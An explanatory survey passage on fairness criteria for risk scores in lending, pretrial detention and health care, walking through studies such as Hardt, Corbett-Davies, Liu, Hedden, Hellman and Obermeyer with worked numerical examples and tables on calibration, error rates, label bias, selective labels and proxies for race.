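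Hardt and colleagues argue that their conditions, equal opportunity and equalized odds, give lenders an incentive to predict more accurately. Under a single cut-off, a lender that predicts a small group's repayment badly refuses creditworthy people in that group. Under either of the two conditions, the lender bears the cost of its poor predictions and can reduce it by collecting better data. The argument is strongest where better data exist. If one group's repayment is inherently harder to predict, the lender keeps bearing the cost and the lotteries continue. All three rules that equalize rates also require the lender to use race in its decisions, which US law may forbid.

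### What the constraints cost in bail decisions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked the same question about pretrial detention, where a fairness condition increases crime as well as costing money. They proved that the best rule without a fairness condition is a single cut-off on the probability of violent crime. The best rule under demographic parity, or under equal false positive rates, has a separate cut-off for each group.

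The proof for equal false positive rates uses an exchange. Suppose a court detains some people with a 10 percent risk while it releases others from the same group with a 40 percent risk. If it instead releases two of the lower-risk people and detains three of the higher-risk people, the expected number of needless detentions stays the same, because 2 × 0.9 = 3 × 0.6, but the court prevents 1.2 expected crimes instead of 0.2. Any rule that isn't a cut-off within each group can be improved by such an exchange.

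To measure the trade-off, they used ProPublica's records on 3,377 Black and white defendants in Broward County. They trained their own model to predict an arrest for a violent crime within two years, without race as an input, and it ranked defendants slightly better than COMPAS (an AUC of 0.75 against 0.73). They set every rule to detain 30 percent of defendants, roughly the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. The results are averages over 100 random splits of the data.

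| Condition | Detainees whom a single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

With a single cut-off, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who would not go on to be arrested for a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Closing this 18-point gap without detaining more people overall would raise violent crime by an estimated 7 percent.

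Whether that is too much is a moral question, and the estimate leaves out some things that might matter to the answer. It treats all violent crimes as equally harmful and all detentions as equally burdensome, and it ignores the longer-term effects of detention on defendants and their families. The researchers kept only people who had a violent arrest within two years or had been free for two full years without one. Barenstein found that a similar rule had put too many recidivists into ProPublica's main dataset, so the same error may affect these figures. The percentages would also change with the share of defendants detained.

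### When easier credit harms borrowers

In both studies, the fairness conditions made outcomes worse for the decision-maker and were supposed to benefit the disadvantaged group. But defaulting on a loan can leave a borrower worse off than being refused one. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) modelled this with the same credit scores, assuming that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal leaves it unchanged.

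If a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points on repayment and falls by 150 on default, the expected change for someone who repays with probability r is 75r − 150(1 − r), which is positive only if r is above two thirds. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan refuses applicants whose chance of repaying is below 80 percent. A somewhat looser cut-off would therefore help applicants between 67 and 80 percent, whose scores would rise on average, but lending to applicants below 67 percent would lower their scores on average. As the lender approves more of a group, the group's average score first rises, then falls, and eventually drops below where it started.

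In the simulation, Black people made up 18 percent of the population and white people 82 percent. When a default cost four times the profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while the maximum-profit and equal opportunity rules both raised it. When a default cost ten times the profit, the lender was stricter with everyone, and demographic parity did not lower Black borrowers' average score.

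A profit-seeking lender equalizes approval rates in the way that loses the least profit. If one group is small, the lender mostly changes that group's cut-off and leaves the majority's nearly alone. The smaller the disadvantaged group, the more likely demographic parity is to raise its approval rate too far.

The same thing happens in the population with two scores. Under a single cut-off, the 300 approved members of group A gain an average of 30 points each, which raises the whole group's average by 15 points. Under equalized odds, the 117 extra borrowers, each with an 80 percent chance of default, lose an average of 105 points each, so the whole group's average falls by 5.5 points instead of rising.

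No fairness condition is always the safest for borrowers. Liu and colleagues found cases in which equal opportunity helps a group and demographic parity harms it, and cases in which the reverse is true. If creditworthy people in the disadvantaged group already have the higher approval rate, equal opportunity can lead a lender to approve fewer people from that group than it would if it only sought profit. Looser cut-offs are more likely to help when credit files understate a group's ability to repay. Liu and colleagues suggest that, instead of applying a fairness condition, a lender could choose the cut-off that raises a group's average score the most, within a fixed limit on lost profit.

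That would require knowing how loans affect people, but the model assumes these effects, including the figures of 75 and 150 points, rather than estimating them from data. The model also covers only one round of lending and measures borrowers' welfare by their average score alone, so it leaves out what they did with the money.

Valdrighi and colleagues extended the model to ask whether a looser cut-off might later pay for itself. An applicant exactly at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If the applicant repays, their score rises, and the next loan to them is profitable on average. If they default, their score falls, and the lender refuses them next time at no further cost. The expected later gain from approving such a person is

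L × (repayment probability after the score has risen − break-even probability).

If a lender loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan (L = 5 and G = 1), it breaks even when the borrower's repayment probability is 83.3 percent. If repaying one loan raises that probability to 90 percent, the later gain is 5 × 0.067, or a third of the profit on a repaid loan.

They simulated 500,000 applicants with L = 5, in three versions in which a repaid loan raised the score by 37.5, 75 or 150 points. A lender that gave some weight to the refusal rate of the worse-off group lowered the cut-off for Black applicants from about 655 to about 620, 580 or 550. Once scores had changed, for every smaller weight on fairness there was a larger one that was at least as good for both the lender and the worse-off group, and better for one of them.

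The result depends on the lender helping one group without restricting the other. When the lender tried to shrink the gap in refusal rates, it also raised the cut-off for white applicants, at one point from about 600 to 700. The lender did best by ignoring fairness, because white applicants were 88 percent of this population and the lost business outweighed the gains.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn against measuring the lender's success by accuracy. In an extreme version of the simulation, repaying a loan had no effect on the score and defaulting lowered it by 150 points. Looser cut-offs then made Black applicants less likely to repay in future, but the lender's accuracy improved because more of its later refusals were correct. This apparent benefit disappeared when the researchers counted only profits and losses on actual loans.

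### Keeping the score calibrated

If a lender buys its scores from another company and applies one cut-off to everybody, that company could still equalize error rates across groups by adjusting the scores. Reich and Vijaykumar show when this is possible with a calibrated score and give a method. First, the company finds the pair of error rates that costs the lender least among those that every group can reach with calibrated scores. Then it moves people between score values, partly at random, so that every value stays calibrated and the lender's cut-off produces the chosen error rates. It does this in the way that changes the scores least.

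In the population with two scores, equal opportunity meant refusing 100 people in group B who score 0.8 and 80 who score 0.2. The company could give all 180 the same calibrated score, which is 0.53 because 96 of them would default. A lender with a cut-off of 0.5 would then refuse them all without looking at anyone's group. A lender with a cut-off of 0.6 would approve them all, so the method would need a different solution.

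This keeps the scores calibrated but makes them less informative. The 80 people with a 20 percent risk now have a score of 0.53. Redlining similarly treated creditworthy people like their neighbours, though for a different purpose. Someone who checked only calibration and the cut-off could not detect the change in scores.

Reich and Vijaykumar tested the method on a US household survey with more than 1,800 inputs. They predicted whether people could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later, and divided them into those with at most a secondary education and those with more. The lender approved only people with about a 90 percent chance of paying.

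| | Lender's loss | Approved among those able to pay, more / less educated |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, most accurate score | 0.517 | 79.5% / 66.1% |
| All inputs, calibrated score with equal opportunity | 0.532 | 72.7% / 72.7% |
| Sensitive inputs left out, most accurate score | 0.591 | 60.3% / 51.8% |

Equal opportunity without calibration gave the same loss of 0.532, so keeping the score calibrated did not increase the lender's loss. Leaving out the sensitive inputs, a common approach, was worse for the lender and for creditworthy people in both groups, and it did not close the gap between the groups. Equal opportunity also had drawbacks for some people. It lowered the approval rate for more educated applicants who could pay, and raised the rate for less educated applicants who could not pay from 26 to 34 percent.

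Some lenders or courts may care more about predictive parity, which a single cut-off on a calibrated score usually violates. Benger and Ligett worked out the most accurate rule that satisfies it, with repayment rates equal across groups among both approved and refused applicants. For each group, they find every pair of these rates that some rule could produce, then pick the best pair available in all groups. As with equalized odds, this generally means different rules for different groups and some random decisions.

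The most accurate ordinary rule classified 88.2 percent of people correctly. Among the applicants it approved, 91 percent of white people and 79 percent of Black people repaid. With the new rule, 91 percent of approved applicants in each group repaid, and accuracy fell to 86.8 percent. Accuracy counts a default and a wrongly refused applicant as equally bad, so a lender's profit could fall by a quite different amount.

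For COMPAS, the best rule flagged Black defendants with scores of 5 or more. For white defendants, the rule was partly random, and the nearest ordinary cut-off was 6. As in the earlier calculation, equal predictive values come with a wider gap in false positive rates. The method becomes harder to use as the number of groups grows, because the same combination of rates has to be possible in every group.

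## Which fairness condition should give way

When a risk score cannot be calibrated within groups and also have equal error rates, someone has to decide which condition matters more. This is a moral question, which the theorems cannot settle. Several philosophers have argued that fairness requires only one of the two conditions, usually calibration. If they are right, there is no dilemma, because a score can violate the other condition without wronging anyone.

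### A fair predictor that fails ten tests

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, looked for an obviously fair predictor and checked which conditions it breaks. If even one fair predictor breaks a condition, fairness does not require that condition. People disagree too much about whether real risk scores are fair, so he used an example with coins.

1. Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins have different biases, and each has a label with its true chance of landing heads.
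2. A second random draw sends each person to room A or room B.
3. The predictor has to guess whose coins will land heads. Each person's score is the number on their coin, and the predictor guesses heads if that number is above 0.5.

Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

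| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Share with tails among people predicted tails | 88% | 60% |
| False positive rate divided by false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Share of wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
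| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| Predicted heads divided by actual heads | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Each row is a proposed fairness condition, and the predictor fails all ten, passing only calibration within groups. Yet it ignores the rooms, it relies on the one relevant fact about each person, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Its results differ between the rooms because the coins in room A have chances of heads further from 0.5, which makes them easier to predict.

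Hedden argues that even if prizes and penalties depended on the coin guesses, nobody would be worse off because of the predictor's attitude to their room. This is his reply to the objection that a guess about a coin cannot be unfair to anyone because it has no consequences.

The coin example rules out the other conditions but gives no positive reason to want calibration. Hedden wants it because without it, the same score is different evidence for different groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, connects this to decisions. If a score of 8 meant an 80 percent chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60 percent for Black defendants, a court that detained everyone with an 8 would in effect require less evidence to detain Black defendants.

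Some writers deny that miscalibration is always unfair. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that people don't think a lack of calibration in ordinary hiring entails unfair bias. The direction of the error also matters. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) imagines an exam that is a poorer guide to men's knowledge than to women's. If the reason is that unprepared men get good grades, men as a group have little to complain about. Long's example is more troubling because the error sends people to jail.

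### What the coins leave out

Hedden acknowledges that races differ from rooms, because race is a basis of historical oppression and influences both people's records and their behavior. But he argues that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary for fairness.

Hedden's argument is a good reply to the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that fairness requires them in some settings, such as where discrimination has shaped one group's records. *People are not coins*, a paper summarized by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, concludes that his argument does not apply to most current automated decision systems, and that some of the conditions he rejects might be necessary for those systems to be fair.

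Hedden also extends his case to real defendants whose records partly reflect injustice. If a random draw splits them between two rooms, a calibrated score can still fail the ten tests without being unfair to anyone on the basis of their room. But the extension still uses a random draw, which makes rooms unlike races.

Real risk scores also differ from the coins in that their developers can often collect better data. Nobody could improve the predictions for room B, because each label already states everything that anyone could know about the coin in advance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 2025 entry *Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar and Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonable losses for others. The coin predictor passes this test, but many real scores might not.

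A calibrated predictor could also ignore information selectively, as redlining lenders did. For example, it could read the labels only in room B and give everyone in room A a score of 0.5. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness. In this example, the unequal error rates that he considers harmless in the original case would be a useful warning.

In another variant, Hedden removes the labels and supposes that every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B a 30 percent chance. The predictor can be calibrated only if it uses the room each person is in. Hedden says he would rather give up blindness to group membership than calibration. In practice, this choice comes up with sex, because the same score can mean a lower risk for a woman than for a man, as it did with COMPAS. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* reports that Wisconsin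 therefore uses separate tools for men and women.

Real people also belong to many groups at once. Suppose 50 Black men, 50 Black women, 50 white men and 50 white women all have a score of 0.5, and police later arrest 35 of the Black men, 15 of the Black women, 15 of the white men and 35 of the white women. The score is calibrated for both races and both sexes, but it means a 70 percent risk for a Black man and a 30 percent risk for a Black woman. Hu (2025), as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, concludes that calibration cannot guarantee that a score means the same thing for every group, because only a perfect predictor is calibrated for every group. A defender of calibration can limit the requirement to socially important groups, but choosing those groups takes knowledge of history and society, and Hedden's example was meant to work without such knowledge.

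Finally, we can tell for certain whether a coin landed heads, but an arrest is only a rough record of a crime. A score calibrated for arrests may be miscalibrated for crimes. Long accepts this and thinks COMPAS is probably miscalibrated for crimes.

### The complaint of the person wrongly labelled high risk

Defendants have an obvious grievance if a court jails them because of a high score when they would have stayed out of trouble. It is less clear that they have a further grievance about race if error rates differ between racial groups. Long examines this question using a less serious case.

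A teacher grades papers from two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has 10 that deserve an A and 20 that deserve a B. The teacher gives 10 Bs in Section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in Section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so the Bs are correct 80 percent of the time in both sections. But 10 percent of the papers that deserve an A in Section 1 get a B, compared with 40 percent in Section 2.

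Filbert, one of the four in Section 2, complains that his section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long answers that Filbert has no reason to wish he had been in Section 1, where a B would also have had a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If he has no reason to prefer Section 1, he has no complaint about unfairness between sections. Similarly, a Black defendant detained by mistake on a score of 8 can object to the mistake, but if an 8 means the same risk for everyone, the defendant cannot say that race increased the chance of that mistake.

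This argument depends on how the errors arise. The teacher recognizes 80 percent of the B papers in each section. If A papers were as easy to recognize in Section 2 as in Section 1, only 1 of the 10 A papers in Section 2 would get a B, not 4. So either the teacher expects less of Section 2, or its A papers look weaker. If the teacher expects less, Filbert would have been better off in Section 1, and Long's premise is false. If the papers look weaker, Filbert's paper would have got a B in either section and the premise holds, but one might still ask why good work in Section 2 looks weak.

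For defendants and borrowers, disadvantage may be a reason to equalize error rates across groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an argument by Grant (2023) that low-risk poor people have trouble proving they are low-risk, because they share features such as a poor neighborhood with people who are not. Grant calls this "evidentiary unfairness" and defends equalized odds as a requirement of fairness. But a court can't tell which people with a bad record are low-risk, so to equalize the error rates it has to apply different standards to people about whom it has the same evidence.

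Long thinks equal error rates appeal to people because they resemble a fair lottery. If the organizers of a trip know that 50 men and 100 women are suitable but have to leave 30 of them behind, each suitable person should have the same 20 percent chance of missing out. A court is in a different position because it doesn't know who would stay out of trouble.

### When equal error rates harm the people they should protect

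Suppose a city wanted to give cash to every defendant at high risk of rearrest, and used COMPAS to identify them. Black defendants would still have the higher false positive rate. To equalize the rates, the city would have to raise the cut-off for Black defendants or lower it for white ones, so some white defendants would get money while Black defendants with the same risk got none. Long argues that a real requirement of fairness would not recommend this.

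One reply is that errors matter because of their consequences, and a false positive that brings someone money does not burden them. We would then equalize the false negative rate, because a false negative denies money to someone who should have received it. But in ProPublica's data, that rate was 48 percent for white defendants and 28 percent for Black defendants, so equalizing it would also favor white defendants over equally risky Black defendants.

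Equalizing error rates can do harm even when a high-risk label leads to jail. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* says this often means treating some low-risk members of one group as high-risk and some high-risk members of the other as low-risk, which can hurt people in both groups. The law professor Aziz Huq also considers the victims of crime. Because many victims of violence are the same race as the offender (about half in the United States between 2012 and 2015), he thinks the test should be whether a policy does a minority group as a whole more good than harm.

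Hellman objects that this changes the question. If an exam gives low grades to many well-prepared men, and less skilled men who never took it get jobs as a result, their gain doesn't make the exam any fairer to the men who took it. The objection is convincing about fairness between the people an algorithm scores, but a court deciding whom to release still has to consider possible victims.

Long does accept separate cut-offs when errors harm one group more than another. If the two kinds of mistake are equally harmful for white defendants, but a needless detention does twice as much harm to Black defendants and their families, the earlier formula for the best cut-off gives 50 percent for white defendants and 67 percent for Black defendants. Using these cut-offs would also reduce the gap in false positive rates, but the justification is the extra harm and does not depend on the base rates.

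### Error ratios as evidence

Hellman argues that calibration and predictive parity mainly concern what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness mostly concerns what the judge does. The balance between false positives and false negatives relates more closely to action. Airport security accepts many false alarms to miss almost no attackers. Criminal courts do the reverse, on the principle that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. A court would clearly be discriminating if it required proof beyond reasonable doubt only for white defendants and convicted Black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, and a difference in the ratio of errors between the two groups could reveal this.

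Hellman therefore compares groups by the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate. In ProPublica's data, this ratio is 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman warns against concluding from this gap that Black defendants were held to a stricter standard, because the ratio also depends on how much evidence of risk there is in each group. In the earlier population with scores of 0.2 and 0.8, using the same cut-off for everyone produced a ratio of 1 in group A and less than 0.1 in group B. In the coin case, the ratios were 3 and 1, even though the base rates were equal.

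Hellman concludes that a difference in the ratio is a reason to suspect unfairness but is not itself unfair. Hedden also allows that failing one of his ten tests may be evidence of unfairness, so the two disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellman argues that even if different base rates fully explain the difference in ratios, an auditor still learns from the ratio how those base rates affect people. Because more is at stake when the ratios differ, an agency has more reason to spend money on checking its records, especially for groups that have suffered discrimination.

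### Compounding injustice

Even accurate records can raise a moral problem. Suppose people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, and a parole board takes this into account. The prediction may be correct, but the board is keeping people in prison longer because somebody else wronged them. Similarly, a score might count leaving school early as a sign of risk when many Black defendants left early because their schools were worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice and argues that decision-makers have a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice into a new area of someone's life, although other reasons can outweigh it.

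The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with the view of Eidelson, who objects to such predictions because of their consequences. He thinks banks and other institutions should care whether their algorithms perpetuate racial stratification because that stratification does harm. Hellman's view gives the parole board a reason to hesitate over any abused prisoner, regardless of race, while on Eidelson's view whether the board has such a reason depends on the effect on society.

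The objection that a score compounds injustice is a serious one against using some inputs, but it is weak support for requiring equal error rates. Even if the parole board could predict perfectly, so that the score was calibrated and both error rates were zero in every group, people who suffered abuse as children would still spend longer in prison on average. The injustice lies in why they are high-risk, and none of the statistical conditions measures that.

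### Assumptions about the world

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) traces disagreements about fairness to rarely stated assumptions. Friedler and colleagues distinguish the qualities a decision-maker cares about from the records it has. A college may care about applicants' perseverance, for example, but have only their questionnaire answers. They call a procedure fair if people who are close in the qualities that matter get similar decisions. Since nobody can observe those qualities directly, the college has to assume how they relate to its records.

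- "What you see is what you get" is the assumption that the records closely reflect the underlying qualities. The college can then be fair by treating applicants with similar records similarly.
- "We're all equal" is the assumption that all groups have similar underlying abilities. A difference between the groups' records must then come from bias in how those records arose, and equal admission rates become a natural goal.

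These assumptions explain disputes over demographic parity better than they explain the COMPAS dispute. Auditors check both calibration and error rates against recorded outcomes, so both checks largely assume that the records are accurate. If the police are quicker to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, both checks can mislead. Demographic parity does not depend on outcome records.

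We cannot tell from the data which assumption is correct, because the underlying qualities are unobservable. The meaning of "equal" is also unclear. *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction* (2022) describes the underlying quantity as the grade a student should have received without discrimination. A prejudiced teacher and a bad school can both lower a student's grade, but only the prejudiced teacher makes the grade understate what the student knows. The same ambiguity arises in lending. If past discrimination left some borrowers poorer, they may really be more likely to default, and a lender that assumes they are equally able to repay could give them loans that harm them.

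### Attempts to reconcile the conditions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Beigang (2023) proposes testing predictive parity and equalized odds only on matched pairs of people who are alike in every respect except the protected attribute. This removes the conflict in the population with two scores if people with the same score are alike in every other relevant way. Group A has 300 people who score 0.8 and 300 who score 0.2, while group B has 100 who score 0.8 and 500 who score 0.2. Matching keeps 100 people at 0.8 and 300 at 0.2 in each group. Both groups then have a base rate of 35 percent, a positive predictive value of 80 percent, a false positive rate of 8 percent and a false negative rate of 43 percent.

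But matching drops 200 high-scoring people from group A, and the reason group A has so many of them may be what worries critics. A model that ignores race also gives both members of every pair the same score, even if it relies heavily on a proxy such as neighborhood. More fundamentally, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that traits such as income or choice of college major partly make up race or sex as a social category, so two people who match on all of them may not differ only in race or sex. Weinberger replies that researchers can avoid this problem by studying the effects of signals of race rather than the effects of race itself.

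Eva (2022) proposes replacing calibration with base-rate tracking, which requires groups' average scores to mirror their base rates. The coin predictor passes, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms, as does any score that is calibrated within groups. Eva argues that it would be unfair to treat two groups as equally risky when one is riskier. The encyclopedia's counterexample is airport screening, where everyone's bags are scanned even though some travelers are more likely than others to carry something forbidden. Eva could answer that an airport can estimate risks accurately and still choose to treat everyone alike.

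A bigger weakness is that base-rate tracking compares only averages. If half of each group has a risk of 80 percent and half 20 percent, a model that gave each half the other's score would still pass. Base-rate tracking also doesn't avoid the impossibility theorem, because the proof needs only the group averages. However, *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) identifies a weaker condition related to calibration that is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Its moral value depends on whether it keeps enough of what made calibration worth having.

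### Changing what happens after the score

Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that resolving the conflict between fairness criteria requires looking beyond the isolated decision procedure. The legal scholar Sandra Mayson, for instance, suggests responding to high risk with support instead of jail, which would make a false positive less harmful. Hellman agrees but expects practical and political obstacles. She also favors using race to decide which other inputs should count. Unstable housing, for example, might predict rearrest for white defendants but not for Black defendants. The resulting gain in accuracy would reduce errors in both groups. She argues that the law allows this use of race more often than developers assume, although it forbids separate cut-offs for each race.

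Hedden compares the problem to charging drivers for entering a city at rush hour. The charge reduces traffic but takes a larger share of poor people's incomes, and a tax cut for low earners may be a better remedy than a complicated system of exemptions. Similarly, a government could leave an accurate score alone and address inequality through criminal justice reform, reparations or different cut-offs. The company that sells the score usually cannot do any of this. If nobody else will act, Hedden accepts that there can be good reason to modify or abandon a score that is itself fair.

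## Biased records and stand-ins for race

An audit that checks calibration or error rates relies on the recorded outcomes being correct. If errors in the records differ by race, as they may when new arrests are used to measure new crimes, a score can pass the audit and still be inaccurate for one group.

### When arrests stand in for crimes

Suppose a county has two groups of 1,000 defendants each, and 400 people in each group go on to commit a crime. Police patrol group A's neighbourhoods more heavily and catch 75 percent of its offenders, but only 50 percent of group B's. The records therefore show 300 arrests in group A and 200 in group B.

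A questionnaire splits each group into 400 people with many warning signs, of whom 300 offend, and 600 people with few, of whom 100 offend. Within each group, the chance of getting caught does not depend on the answers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Many warning signs: commit a crime | 75% | 75% |
| Many warning signs: have an arrest | 56% | 38% |
| Few warning signs: commit a crime | 17% | 17% |
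| Few warning signs: have an arrest | 13% | 8% |

Suppose a developer trains a score on the arrests, using inputs that reveal each person's group. People with many warning signs will score 0.56 in A and 0.38 in B. Those scores are calibrated to arrests within both groups. But a court with a cut-off of 0.5 would detain 400 people in A and nobody in B, although the 400 people in B with the same answers are just as likely to offend.

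An audit against arrests can also find unfairness where there is none. If the court instead labelled as high risk everyone with many warning signs, it would treat the groups alike, and the actual false positive rate would be 17 percent in both. The auditor, seeing only arrests, would calculate 25 percent for A and 31 percent for B, and a positive predictive value of 56 percent for A and 38 percent for B. The label would look unfair to B, the group the police watch less, because the auditor would count each flagged offender whom the police miss as a false positive.

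The records alone would not reveal this, because they would look the same if police caught every offender and members of A really did offend more often. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls the problem label bias and notes that Black and white people who commit the same offence often face different rates of arrest and conviction, particularly for low-level crimes such as minor drug use. According to the paper, there is no easy solution. Practitioners often switch to an outcome they think is less affected, and arrest for violence is a plausible choice. The reconviction measure planned for PATTERN could still be biased, since conviction rates can differ too.

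### A health-care score that predicted cost

Researchers can measure label bias when they have a second, better record of what the score was meant to predict. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) had such a record for a commercial score that US health systems used to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. A high score therefore benefited the patient. By industry estimates, tools of this type covered about 200 million people a year.

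The data came from a large academic hospital and covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. The score used insurance claims from the previous year, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the following year.

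The score was close to calibrated for cost. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Diagnosis counts depend partly on who gets to see a doctor, but laboratory results confirmed the difference in health. At the same score, Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia.

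Cost understated Black patients' illness because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on them than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to research on other barriers, including transport, work and childcare, and on distrust and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because the score accurately forecast spending, it reproduced the spending gap.

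They then trained three new models on the same kind of inputs, changing only the target. "Avoidable" cost means the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% of scores | Share of all chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients among the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
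| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group and made predictions of cost modestly worse. A better-known, larger figure from the same study, that Black patients would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent of those automatically identified, comes from a simulation. It replaces healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the marginal patients are equally ill. The simulation uses each patient's actual later health, which isn't available when a model makes its predictions, so the table is a better guide to what a new target could achieve.

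Doctors made the final choice for many patients but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3 percent expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group and named the algorithm as Impact Pro, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. They told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and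 Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) tested a tool that compares possible targets before anyone deploys a model. With records on only 1,024 patients, the tool could identify which of the three targets in the table was least distorted by race.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Some outcomes are missing from the records. A bank can't learn whether an applicant would repay a loan unless it lends to them, and a court sees new arrests mainly among the defendants it releases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes are recorded.

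It distorts every error rate. The invented group of 100 defendants again serves as an example, with 50 labelled high risk and 50 labelled low risk. If the court released them all, police would rearrest 30 of the high-risk group and 10 of the low-risk group. Suppose instead that the court releases everyone labelled low risk but only some of those labelled high risk.

| High-risk defendants released | All 50 | 25 at random | 10 at random | 10 whom the judge has reason to trust |
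|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrested among them | 30 | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Apparent base rate | 40% | 33% | 27% | 22% |
| Apparent false positive rate | 33% | 20% | 9% | 15% |
| Apparent false negative rate | 25% | 40% | 63% | 77% |
| Apparent positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% | 30% |

Detaining high-risk defendants removes both correct and incorrect high-risk labels from the data, so the measured false positive rate is too low and the measured false negative rate too high. The measured positive predictive value stays accurate if judges release high-risk defendants at random. But if judges use information missing from the records to correctly release those who are less risky than their label suggests, the measured positive predictive value is too low, and the label looks much less reliable than it is.

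Missing outcomes also distort comparisons between groups. If the court released 25 high-risk members of one group and 10 of another, identical group, the auditor would find false positive rates of 20 and 9 percent, a gap caused entirely by past release decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity is the exception because checking it requires no outcomes.

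Analysts usually correct for missing outcomes by predicting them. They fit a model to approved applicants and apply it to refused applicants with similar records, which lenders call reject inference. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) sets out two assumptions behind this method. The lender must not have acted on relevant information that is missing from the data, and every kind of applicant must have had some chance of approval. The first assumption fails in the last column of the table. Extrapolating from the 10 trusted defendants would give the other 40 a risk of 30 percent, but their true risk is 68 percent.

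Coston and colleagues tested the method with 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 45 percent of them. They simulated an outcome for every applicant, hid the outcomes of unfunded applicants, and compared predicted risk between poorer and richer regions. Testing only on funded applicants understated the disparities of all the models and made some look more accurate than they were. Models that used predicted outcomes for unfunded applicants did better. But the simulation made default depend only on recorded information, so it could not test how well the method works when a loan officer knows something that is not in the file.

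*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) uses other evidence on refused mortgage applicants. More than 90 percent of applicants had other credit, such as a card or a car loan, and credit reports show whether they fell 90 days behind on it within two years. The paper also uses the timing of government examinations under the Community Reinvestment Act, which encourages banks to lend throughout their local areas. Banks approve more loans just before an examination. The extra borrowers are people the bank would normally have narrowly refused, so their defaults indicate how risky such applicants are.

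### Why deleting race does not remove it

The health-care score did not use race, but its target was enough to bias it. Even with a perfect target, leaving out race may do little to prevent bias, because other inputs can together stand in for race even if none does alone.

Suppose a lender has 400 past borrowers, 200 from each of two racial groups, A and B. It knows only their postcode and whether their income is high or low. The default rate is 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, because B's members have fewer savings. Within each group, default is unrelated to postcode or income.

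| Postcode and income | Group A | Group B | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| North, high income | 90 | 10 | 11% |
| North, low income | 10 | 90 | 19% |
| South, high income | 10 | 90 | 19% |
| South, low income | 90 | 10 | 11% |

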